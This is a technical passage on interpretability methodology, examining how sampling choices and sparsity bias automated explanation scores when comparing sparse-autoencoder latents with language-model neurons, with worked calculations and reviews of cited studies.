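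| Firing rate on ordinary text | Share of fragments that qualify | Active share within them | Score on ordinary text | Score on qualifying fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 47% | 2.1% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The filter removes most of the penalty for activating rarely. If activations were clustered, the active share would be higher, and the filter would help sparse units even more. So the random-only scores of latents may be too low because strong activations are missing, or too high because most inactive text is missing. Which error is larger depends on how often the simulator marks tokens as active in text where the latent never fires, which the filter excludes.

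*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* also applied both kinds of sampling to neurons and SAE latents, using GPT-2-style models with one to three layers. The scores are averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Neurons, top-and-random | Neurons, random-only | SAE latents, top-and-random | SAE latents, random-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
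| Two layers | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Three layers | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.022 |

The one-layer model behaves as the calculation predicts. On random text, its latents' scores fall by almost half and its neurons' scores don't fall. In the other two models, scores for neurons and latents fall by about the same proportion. These results are weak evidence either way, because the simulator was LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, and every score is below 0.1, which leaves little for the sampling to change.

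### Telling fragments apart

Top-and-random sampling can also favour dense units. The 2023 post on early SAE experiments found this in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. On top-and-random fragments, latents from layer 2 of the small model Pythia-70M scored no higher on average than the individual coordinates of the vector. When the post scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the latents beat every alternative on both sets.

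Some residual-stream coordinates stay high through an entire fragment, such as one made up largely of numbers. Given an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists", the simulator can predict high values throughout such a fragment and low values in the random ones. The correlation over the combined sample is then high, even though the predictions have little or no relation to how the unit's activation varies within a fragment.

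A made-up example shows how much this is worth. Suppose that a dense unit averages 8 in the top fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The simulator predicts one constant for the top fragments and a lower constant for the random ones. The difference between the groups contributes a variance of 12.25 and the variation within them contributes 4, so the correlation is

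$$r = \sqrt{\frac{12.25}{12.25 + 4}} \approx 0.87.$$

The same kind of prediction scores lower on a sparse unit that has a value of 8 on a fifth of the tokens in the top fragments and zero everywhere else. The total variance is 5.76 and the difference between the groups accounts for only 0.64 of it, so the correlation is 0.33. To score well on the sparse unit, the simulator has to find the right tokens, whereas identifying the relevant fragments is enough for the dense unit.

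Requiring random fragments to vary makes this difference larger. A sparse latent's random fragments must then contain whatever the latent responds to, so they tend to resemble its top fragments in subject. The 2023 post suggests this as a reason why giving other directions a threshold, which makes them sparser, did not noticeably raise their top-and-random scores. A dense unit's random fragments can be about anything, so they are easy to tell from its top fragments.

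It is unclear how often this artefact matters in practice. Cunningham and colleagues later used top-and-random sampling on residual-stream latents from newly trained dictionaries and found that the latents were far ahead in the early layers. Their lead shrank in later layers, where they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and only slightly ahead in the last layer. The artefact could have contributed to this decline, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest other causes, such as SAEs working less well in later layers or the latents there being harder to explain from the input text. Scoring the two kinds of fragment separately, as in the 2023 post, would help distinguish these possibilities.

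### Sampling across the range of activation

Bricken and colleagues objected that, for a sparse unit, top-and-random sampling mainly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. They also objected that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples, while their other meanings show up at lower activations.

Each unit's score was based on 60 examples of nine tokens each, which gives 540 predictions. Half of the examples covered the unit's whole activation range, which was divided into evenly spaced intervals from zero to the unit's maximum. Six of these examples came from the top interval and two from each of twelve others. Another ten examples were random. The last twenty contained the tokens that activate the unit most, but in other contexts. For a unit that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these would be examples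 of "the" in other kinds of writing.

The last group addresses the "stop" problem because it consists of likely near misses, which random text rarely contains. An explanation that names the right token but leaves out the context should produce false positives on many of these examples.

Interval sampling still over-represents active tokens. If each interval example contains at least one, a latent is active on at least about 5% of the scored tokens, however rare it is. Most units have many weak activations and few strong ones, but drawing equal numbers of examples from evenly spaced intervals makes the distribution of strengths roughly uniform, with a standard deviation 0.58 times the mean. By the formula for a perfect on/off prediction, a unit active on 12% of the sampled tokens would have a Pearson score of 0.85 with a uniform distribution, compared with 0.68 with an exponential one.

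*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* built its own version of this test, with eight-token excerpts and three-token out-of-context excerpts. Adding an SAE to GPT-2 raised the score by 6.5 points with top-and-random sampling but by 38.1 points with the short excerpts, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. The paper also trained SAEs on CRATE, a type of transformer with sparse coding built into its layers. Adding an SAE to CRATE lowered the score by 10.2 points with top-and-random sampling but raised it by 34.8 points with the short excerpts.

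The paper describes the short-excerpt test as biased toward sparse activations, because a simulator can find a lone active token more easily among eight tokens than among 64. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in how many excerpts come from the top, middle and bottom of a unit's activation range, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this mix from the effect of excerpt length.

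### Weights that undo the enrichment

A researcher can keep the extra active tokens and correct for them by weighting each token. Suppose a sample of 1,000 tokens contains 100 active ones, for a unit whose natural firing rate is 0.1%. If inactive tokens have a weight of 1, giving each active token a weight of about 0.009 restores the natural rate. The earlier simulator marks 90 active tokens, with a total weight of 0.81, and 9 inactive tokens, with a total weight of 9. The weighted precision is 8% and the weighted correlation is 0.27, the same as on ordinary text.

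Bricken and colleagues call their version importance scoring. A token from a random example has a weight of 1. A token from interval $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = p \times \pi_i,$$

where $p$ is the unit's firing rate and $\pi_i$ is the share of its activations that fall in that interval. The out-of-context examples take the weight of the top interval. These weights replace the plain averages and sums in the correlation with weighted ones.

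For a latent with a firing rate of 0.1%, each of the 450 tokens outside the random examples has a weight of at most 0.001, so together they weigh at most 0.45. The 90 tokens in the random examples have a total weight of 90. The random examples therefore carry at least 99.5% of the weight, although they make up a sixth of the sample.

This removes the bias but leaves a very noisy score, because the estimate of the false-positive rate depends almost entirely on 90 inactive tokens. A simulator whose true rate is 1% has a 40% chance of producing no false positives on those tokens. If its recall is 0.9 and the weights restore the natural firing rate exactly, it scores 0.95 with no false positives and 0.26 with one.

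Bricken and colleagues also warned that importance scoring favours overly restrictive explanations, which concentrate on what a latent does not fire for. The same numbers support this warning, since an explanation that finds only a tenth of the active tokens but causes no false positives would score 0.32, higher than the explanation that finds nine tenths of them but causes one false positive.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weights changed neurons' scores less because polysemantic neurons have more nonzero activations in the random examples, so those examples test an explanation both on text where the neuron fires and on text where it does not. A higher firing rate also leaves less enrichment for the weights to undo, whether or not the neuron is polysemantic.

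Choosing better inactive examples would reduce the noise. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for image models. Human raters decide whether an explanation fits each image, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activation. Rating every image in the dataset would cost about \$600 per neuron and explanation, but a small uniform sample may contain no images that fit the explanation, the same problem as an empty text sample.

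They solve this by using SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, to estimate how well each image fits the explanation. They then sample each image with a probability that depends on the product of the neuron's standardised activation and SigLIP's standardised estimate. They weight each sampled image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by the probability with which they drew it, so that the sample estimates the correlation over the whole dataset.

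Suppose the neuron is active on one image in a thousand and the explanation fits one image in a thousand. By the sampling formula, an image that fits the explanation but does not activate the neuron is about 500 times as likely to enter the sample as an image that does neither. An image that does both is about a thousand times as likely to enter as one that only fits the explanation. The method therefore directs more of the raters' effort to likely false positives, which Bricken and colleagues' weighted scheme includes only if they happen to appear among the random examples.

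Oikarinen and colleagues report that this method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. A simpler version that used only the neuron's activation did worse, but still much better than uniform sampling. Rating errors are a separate problem. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and for a rare concept even a much smaller error rate produces more false positives than true ones, so the method also combines several ratings of each image. A language-model simulator that marks irrelevant tokens would cause the same problem in text, and no choice of weights would remove it.

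The noise is large in practice even without weights. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores for latents from Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were steadier but still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text. The paper recommends reporting the text collection, the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, and the number of independent draws. Averaging over many latents or draws reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias from enrichment, which affects every draw in the same direction.

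### Units that never receive a score

Sampling rules also determine which units researchers can score. Cunningham and colleagues skip a unit if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 fragments. This rule almost never excludes a neuron, but it can exclude a latent that fires rarely. The fragments contain 3.2 million tokens in total, so a latent that never fires more than once in a fragment must fire on at least one token in 160,000 to be scored. A latent that fires ten times in each fragment where it appears must fire ten times as often. Among latents with the same firing rate, the rule is therefore more likely to exclude those whose activations are concentrated in a few passages, as might happen with a latent for a rare language or file format.

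*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* shows how many latents such rules can remove. It used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection of text. To get about 250 active latents, it had to start with 300 candidates for Pythia-160M and 2,000 for the larger model Apertus-8B. Requiring exactly ten activating examples would have removed a further 51% of the Apertus latents. The choice of text also affects how many latents are active. In the Pile, a mixed collection that resembles the SAE's training data, 258 Pythia latents had at least one activating example, compared with 215 in Wikipedia.

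Excluding latents raises the average score if the excluded ones are harder to explain than the rest, and Bricken and colleagues' account suggests that they are. Besides the dead latents, they left out 292 that almost never fire, and they report anecdotally that almost none of this ultralow-density group were interpretable. They regard the group as a by-product of SAE training that does not correspond to anything in the language model. That is a reasonable ground for leaving it out of a study of what the model represents, but a weaker one in a comparison of SAE latents with neurons as units of analysis.

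If all 292 had scored zero, including them would have lowered the average over latents that ever fire by about 7%, for example from 0.50 to 0.46. The effect could be much larger for some of the MLP dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained. They report that in a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer has neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. The average for such a dictionary could therefore cover only a minority of its latents, while the average for neurons covers nearly all of them.

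## Comparisons of dictionary units with neurons made equally sparse

Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents still scored higher than other directions on random text, but this could be because the latents are rarely active. A matched-sparsity baseline tests this by giving neurons or other directions a threshold like the one that keeps latents at zero on most tokens, then scoring them again. If their scores now match the latents' scores, the latents' advantage came from being rarely active; otherwise, it probably came from the directions that the SAE learned.

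### Three comparisons and their baselines

In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units of each kind from the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The dictionaries had 1,024 latents for a stream with 512 coordinates. Even in the early layers, where the latents' lead was largest, many scored modestly. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31. Their explanations included words beginning with "w" (0.55) and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11).

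The alternatives were much denser than the latents. Cunningham and colleagues set the negative values of coordinates and random directions to zero, which leaves a direction active on about half of all tokens if its values are symmetric around zero. The coordinates are also not neurons, because no activation function acts on them individually. The study found them no easier to explain than random directions. In the MLP layers, which do contain neurons, many latents were easier to explain than the neurons.

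Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the ReLU neurons of their one-layer model and found that Claude could explain and predict the latents significantly better. They did not threshold the neurons to make them equally sparse. Firing rate alone makes little difference to their main score, the Spearman correlation, if simulators always predict correctly when a unit is active. At the average firing rates on their random examples, a perfect on/off prediction would score 1.00 for latents and 0.94 for neurons.

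In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. They compared it with two other designs, scoring 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Gemini Flash wrote the explanations and simulated the activations, and the score was the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations. The simulator was given the same sequences as the explainer, but not the true activations, so an explanation could score well by describing those particular sequences.

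The baseline was a JumpReLU SAE with random weights, applied to the residual stream at layer 20. Its units are random directions with a threshold. These units scored markedly worse than trained latents, but their average score was clearly above zero. The comparison included no neurons.

The random units were probably not sparse either. For training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activation vectors to a typical length of 1 and started every threshold at 0.001. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the component of such a vector along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017, in size. If the baseline used the same starting values, its units were active on almost half of all tokens on average. In a trained SAE with 75 of 131,072 latents active per token, the average latent is active on only 0.06% of tokens. The result shows that trained latents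 are easier to explain than random directions, but it does not separate the effect of training from the effect of sparsity.

### Equal firing rates with different activation strengths

There are two common ways to make a unit sparse. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues use a negative bias before ReLU, which sets small values to zero and lowers the rest by a fixed amount. JumpReLU and top-k rules leave the values they keep unchanged. A top-k rule keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

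This choice can matter more than the firing rate. If a direction's values follow a normal distribution with mean zero, as those of a random direction roughly might, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, both methods leave the unit active on 2.3% of tokens. The table gives the relative spread $c$ of the active values and the Pearson score of a perfect on/off prediction.

| Treatment | Firing rate | Relative spread $c$ | Score of a perfect on/off prediction |
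|---|---|---|---|
| Negative values set to zero | 50% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Two standard deviations subtracted, then negative values set to zero | 2.3% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Values below two standard deviations set to zero, the rest kept | 2.3% | 0.14 | 0.99 |

Subtracting the threshold leaves many active values just above zero, so the relative differences between them remain large. If the values keep their full size, they all lie at or slightly above two standard deviations, and an on/off prediction captures nearly all the variance. A baseline can therefore match the firing rate of a set of latents and still be much easier or harder to score well on. Explanations of random directions are unlikely to reach these limits, but the same difference affects units that do have a meaning.

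### Thresholded neurons and unthresholded latents

The 2023 post on early SAE experiments tested the effect of the threshold most directly. It removed the negative bias from the latents, and gave neurons and random directions a negative bias of proportional size, followed by ReLU. It scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind, using a dictionary of 2,048 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-70M with 2,048 neurons.

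| Directions | Without a negative bias | With a negative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | Better than neurons and random directions on top-and-random text, almost useless on random text | Better than neurons and random directions on both kinds of text |
| Neurons and random directions | Worse than latents on both kinds of text | No noticeable gain on top-and-random text, perhaps a slight gain on random text |

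Neurons thresholded to be as sparse as the latents still scored lower, so rare activation alone does not explain the latents' high scores. This is the best evidence from simulation scores that the learned directions matter.

But the threshold matters too, because without it a learned direction lost nearly all its predictive value on random fragments. Removing the threshold probably leaves the direction's strongest fragments, and so the explanation written from them, much the same, but it adds weak values to the activity that the explanation has to predict. So the threshold raises a latent's score partly by removing variation that its explanation could not have predicted. Removing weak activity from neurons in the same way did little to raise their scores.

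The unthresholded latents also allow a comparison between two kinds of dense unit. The learned directions scored higher on top-and-random text, but this result is less convincing than it looks because a dense unit can score well on such text if its explanation merely identifies the right fragments. The same directions failed on random text, which suggests that their explanations did little more than that.

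Bricken and colleagues' case studies suggest why a threshold does not turn a neuron into something like a latent. The neuron closest to a latent for base64 strings had a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. For a latent that responds to Hebrew, the closest neuron had a correlation of 0.1, and no neuron had Hebrew text among its top examples. Raising a threshold removes a neuron's weakest activations first, so if a neuron responds to Hebrew only weakly, the threshold will remove its responses to Hebrew and keep its responses to whatever activates it more strongly.

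The post's control matched the relative size of the bias, but the post does not report the resulting firing rates. This is an important gap because the same relative bias can leave very different rates. A threshold four standard deviations above the mean leaves 0.003% of values active under a normal distribution, but 0.17% under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. If latents have heavier tails than neurons, a proportional bias makes neurons fire less often than latents, so the scored text contains fewer neuron activations. The threshold also changed which random fragments qualified for scoring.

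### Keeping only the largest values

In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues noted that a PCA direction is active across half of activation space, while a latent's negative bias restricts it to a smaller region. To test whether this difference explained the scores, they allowed only K directions of PCA or ICA to be active on any token. They set K to the average number of active latents in a dictionary trained on the same layer, with as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

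The restriction explained at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage. The test matches sparsity better than the post does. Both sets contain 512 units and have the same average number active per token, so their average firing rate per unit is also the same. The remaining PCA and ICA values keep their full size, whereas the bias shrinks the latents' values. This makes high scores easier for PCA and ICA to achieve if the values are roughly normal, but they still scored lower than the latents.

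Even when average sparsity is equal, units can differ greatly in how often they are active. PCA orders its directions by how much the activations vary along them, so the first few tend to have the largest values and will fill most of the K places. Those directions stay dense while many others are almost never active. ICA, the strongest alternative before the restriction, usually scales its components to equal variance, which should spread the places more evenly. The appendix did not apply the restriction to neurons or to residual-stream coordinates.

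An early version of the paper by Paulo and colleagues concludes that SAE latents are much more interpretable than neurons, "even when neurons are sparsified using top-k postprocessing". This comes closer than the other controls to comparing latents with equally sparse neurons. But it provides little evidence about bias in correlation-based scores, because Paulo and colleagues grade explanations mainly by whether they separate text that activates a unit from text that doesn't.

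A top-k rule also fixes how many units are active per token rather than how often each one fires. Bricken and colleagues' model has 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, so if equal numbers of each were active per token, the average neuron would fire eight times as often as the average latent. To match the average firing rates, k for the neurons would have to be an eighth of the number of active latents.

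Even that would leave the distribution of firing rates unmatched. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 latents, an average of 51 of which are active at once, so the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600. But across SAEs of this size, they found that 30% of latents fired on no more than one token in 50,000 in their sample of web text. A stricter control, which none of these experiments used, would pair each latent with a neuron thresholded to fire equally often and also compare the relative spread of their active values.

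### Whether sparser units score higher

Another way to look for the bias is to vary sparsity within one kind of unit. Bills and colleagues did this with neurons by training small language models with activation functions that force more zeros. As the neurons became sparser, scores on random text rose consistently, but scores on top-activating text showed a less clear pattern. The sparser models were worse at predicting text.

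This fits the calculation for on/off predictions, in which the score of a unit with exponentially distributed strengths rises by up to 0.13 as its firing rate falls from 50% to 0.1%. It also fits the view that training under a sparsity constraint gives neurons clearer meanings. Changing the activation function changes what the neurons learn, so the experiment cannot distinguish a bias in the score from a real improvement.

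Bricken and colleagues have some evidence that sparsity alone is not enough to make each neuron respond to one kind of thing. They tried to remove superposition by training models with very sparse activations, to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain this with a toy example. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron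 that responds to two features, even though there is no superposition.

An explanation that mentions only A would have a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1 for this neuron. In the toy data, where the neuron is on half the time, the explanation's phi coefficient is 0.58. If A and B were both very rare, it would be 0.71. A unit can therefore score higher because it is rarely active, even if its meaning is no clearer.

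Cunningham and colleagues checked whether a latent's score was related to the shape of its activation distribution. They calculated each latent's skew, which measures how far the distribution leans towards large positive values, and its kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values. Both had a weak positive correlation with top-and-random scores, but the paper's text and table give different figures.

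| Property of a latent's activations | Correlation with score, in the text | Correlation with score, in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Skew | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Kurtosis | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Mean | not given | −0.09 |
| Variance | not given | 0.02 |

Rounding or a rerun could explain the difference for skew, but the two kurtosis figures are too far apart to be explained by rounding, and which property matters more depends on which set of figures is used. In both sets, each property accounts for 2% to 6% of the variance in scores.

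Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of sparsity. For a unit that is almost always zero, it is approximately

$$\text{kurtosis} \approx \frac{1}{p}\times\frac{\overline{a^4}}{\big(\overline{a^2}\big)^2},$$

where $p$ is the firing rate and the bars are averages over the active tokens alone. The second factor is 1 if all active values are equal and 6 if they follow an exponential distribution. A kurtosis of 6,000 could therefore belong to a latent that fires on one token in 6,000, always with the same strength, or to one that fires on one token in 1,000 with exponential strengths. A perfect on/off prediction would score 1.00 for the first and 0.71 for the second. Rarity and variable strength both raise kurtosis, but variable strength makes high scores harder to reach.

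Cunningham and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign of real features. Many other active features interfere with any given direction, and their small influences add up to roughly normal noise. A direction that corresponds to a real feature should have a heavy tail that stands out from this noise. ICA selects directions whose values are far from normal, which would explain why it did best among the alternatives. On this account, sparser units score higher because they are more likely to be meaningful, and controlling for sparsity would remove some of what the score is supposed to measure.

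The latents that fire most often appear to be harder to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this for JumpReLU latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, as earlier work had for another type of SAE. Such latents make up less than 0.06% of the latents in any of their SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues found similar average scores for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions. Neither result suggests that firing rate has much effect on scores at the rates where most latents fire, which agrees with the calculation that the gain from rarity levels off at firing rates below about 10%.

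### Evidence that does not use activation correlation

If the score alone produced the latents' advantage, that advantage should disappear under other kinds of test. Bricken and colleagues ran two such tests that bear directly on their comparison.

In the first comparison, one of the paper's authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals of each unit's activation range and judged each interval against an interpretation of the whole unit, covering 412 intervals from 162 units. The rubric allowed up to 14 points, for confidence in the interpretation, its agreement with the active tokens and with the tokens the unit makes more likely, and its specificity. The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron.

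Sampling evenly across the range keeps the firing rate out of the calculation, but sparsity could still affect the ratings indirectly. Specificity is worth up to 3 points, and rare units probably get more specific interpretations. The rater might also have guessed which units were latents from how few tokens were active in the examples. But 3 points cannot explain a gap of 12, and such guesses seem unlikely to explain it either. The larger limitation is that all the ratings came from one person with a stake in the result.

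The second test used a unit's effect on the model's output. Each unit makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, and in a one-layer model this effect can be measured directly from the weights. Claude received a unit's explanation and 100 tokens, half of them random and half ranked 10th to 60th among the tokens the unit promoted most strongly. Claude had to decide whether each token would plausibly follow text that activates the unit.

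Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. Guessing would give 50%. The medians, from the paper's appendix, are 74% and 53%. For every unit, half of the tokens are correct answers, however often the unit fires, so there are no long runs of zeros and no difference in base rates. SAE training also never uses the weights that turn activations into predictions, so it could not have fitted the latents to this test.

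The explainer saw each unit's ten most strongly promoted tokens along with the text examples, so the test is not entirely separate from the explanations. Those ten tokens did not appear in the test, but similar ones probably did. This could help any unit, sparse or dense, whose promoted tokens have something in common. The result is therefore good evidence that latents have more coherent effects than neurons, at least in this small model.

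Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled text instead of explanations. Their five datasets include film reviews labelled positive or negative and news labelled by four categories. For each unit in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared the distributions of its activations under the different labels. Their separability score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units.

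| Units | IMDB (film reviews) | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | SST-2 (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state components | 0.259 | 0.339 | 0.296 | 0.405 | 0.183 |
| About 16,000 latents, 116 active | 0.364 | 0.649 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.386 |
| About 65,000 latents, 93 active | 0.392 | 0.692 | 0.427 | 0.680 | 0.219 |

Latents separate the labels better on every dataset, but this score is also biased toward sparse units. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from a single label. If they count only nonzero values as activations, a latent that fires on one text always scores 1, whatever it responds to. With two equally common labels, a latent that fires on three texts at random has a 25% chance of scoring 1. The paper's "neurons" are hidden-state components, not MLP neurons. They take nonzero values on practically every text, so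 they cannot benefit from this rule.

Greater sparsity does not always raise the scores, though. On SST-2, the larger and sparser dictionary scores barely higher than the hidden-state components. In a separate test on the same dataset, separability fell by 18% when the number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55. If the rule for single-label units mostly determined the score, greater sparsity should have raised it.

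Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the model's processing while leaving the others intact. Their method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. They scored it by subtracting the average loss of accuracy on the other concepts from the loss on the target concept, and did the same for the model's confidence. The SAEs gave better results than the hidden state in 36 of 40 comparisons. On DBpedia, for example, the accuracy difference was 0.113 for the hidden state and between 0.274 and 0.399 for four SAEs.

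For this experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts, so very rare latents cannot account for the result. Sparsity still helps more directly, because scaling down a latent has no effect on text where it is already zero. This is an advantage for model editing, but it isn't evidence about explanations. The advantage also depends on the editing method, since the SAEs did better in only 11 of 40 comparisons when all the activations of the selected units were set to zero.

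### Neurons as a sparse basis

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that neurons are dense and that an SAE is needed to get sparse units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption with experiments on circuits, which are sets of units that together produce the model's behaviour on a particular task. In these experiments, circuits made of MLP neurons could be as small as circuits of SAE latents and work equally well.

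Their main task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". For each type of unit in Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated how much every unit contributed to this difference and kept those with the largest contributions as the circuit. They replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured how much of the difference remained. They also removed the circuit to check that the difference disappeared.

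About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline, and each of these mixes the activations of many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced the usual method of estimating contributions with a more accurate one called RelP, which closed the remaining gap with the SAEs. MLP neurons were also competitive with SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models.

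The first change also matters for the comparisons of explanation scores. Cunningham and colleagues' main baseline is residual-stream coordinates, Fereidouni and colleagues' is hidden-state components, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues' is random directions. All of these may be weaker baselines than MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues and the 2023 post did use MLP neurons, and latents scored higher in both cases.

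Arora and colleagues, however, measure sparsity by how many units a task requires, not by how many tokens activate a unit. A neuron that is active on every token can be irrelevant to subject–verb agreement, especially since the test replaces the neuron's activation with its average and so ignores constant activity. The result therefore does not show that neurons activate on few tokens, and Arora and colleagues did not compare the explanation scores of neurons and latents.

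A high firing rate is a poor reason to call neurons a dense basis. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on 1% of tokens, and small random values with a standard deviation of 0.1 are added on every token. If any positive value counts as active, the neuron's firing rate is about 50%. A prediction that marks only the 1% would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with its activations, because the small values contribute so little to the variance. The neuron therefore scores almost exactly like a sparse unit, but matching by firing rate would misclassify it as dense unless the activity threshold excluded the small values. How many real neurons behave like this is an open question, and the answer would determine how much of the score gap between dictionary units and neurons sparsity could explain.

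Arora and colleagues also object to a baseline that resembles the matched-sparsity controls. Earlier work on circuits compared learned units only with neurons thresholded by activation, whereas Arora and colleagues argue that the simplest comparison is with unmodified neurons. They are clearly right about circuits, since a threshold discards activity that the model may use. For explanation scores, both comparisons are useful, because thresholded neurons test the effect of rare activation and unmodified neurons test whether the SAE is worth having.

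Negative activations further complicate the comparison. A neuron in Llama can be strongly positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately. One neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden". Setting negative values to zero leaves the second pattern out of the score, while keeping both signs means one explanation has to cover two unrelated patterns. An SAE could give each pattern its own latent, so a fairer baseline might count each neuron as two units.

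Some single neurons have clear roles. Arora and colleagues tested a model on 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" while changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23, whose description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of the questions, this alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

A neuron with a clear role can still get a poor automatic explanation. For the negative side of a neuron in layer 19, the automatic description begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which fits almost any text. Arora and colleagues read the neuron's top examples themselves and found that it responds to plural subjects in English, which is the information subject–verb agreement requires. The neuron would probably score low in a simulation based on the automatic description, because the description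 is too vague to show this role.

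## Tests of the metric against known labels, noise and untrained networks

Nobody knows the correct explanation of most units, so when latents score higher than neurons, it is hard to tell whether they are easier to explain or the score is biased toward them. But a few units have a known meaning. An image classifier's output neuron for "lizard" should respond to lizards, and a language model's output neuron for the token "the" should be active where "the" comes next. Researchers can make the correct explanation of such a unit less accurate in a controlled way and check whether its score falls.

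### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a list of labels, with a 1 for each input that fits it and a 0 for the rest. Their Missing Labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which makes the explanation too narrow. Their Extra Labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, which makes the explanation too broad. A metric detects the damage to a neuron's explanation if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric must detect the damage more than 90% of the time in every version of the tests.

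The experiments covered eight sets of units, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors for bird features, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. The study also simulated ideal neurons, which are on exactly where the correct label is 1. Five of the 18 metrics passed.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, AUPRC |
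| Failed Missing Labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed Extra Labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, top-and-random Pearson correlation |
| Failed both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation, top-and-random Spearman correlation |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUC and AUPRC summarise a classifier's errors over all thresholds, and the "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the unit and the explanation. Accuracy fails because it gives credit for true negatives, so if a concept fits one input in a thousand, deleting half of its labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005.

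Pearson correlation passes on the full data because, for a rare concept, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. Halving either one lowers a perfect score to about 0.71, however rare the concept is. Top-and-random sampling applies the same formula to only 50 inputs, 25 from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random, so it misses nearly all the false labels.

A short calculation reproduces the simulated results. If a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, doubling its labels adds false labels to a fraction $p$ of all inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one false label is $1-(1-p)^{25}$.

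| Firing rate | Score fell, full data | Score fell, top-and-random | Chance of a false label among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
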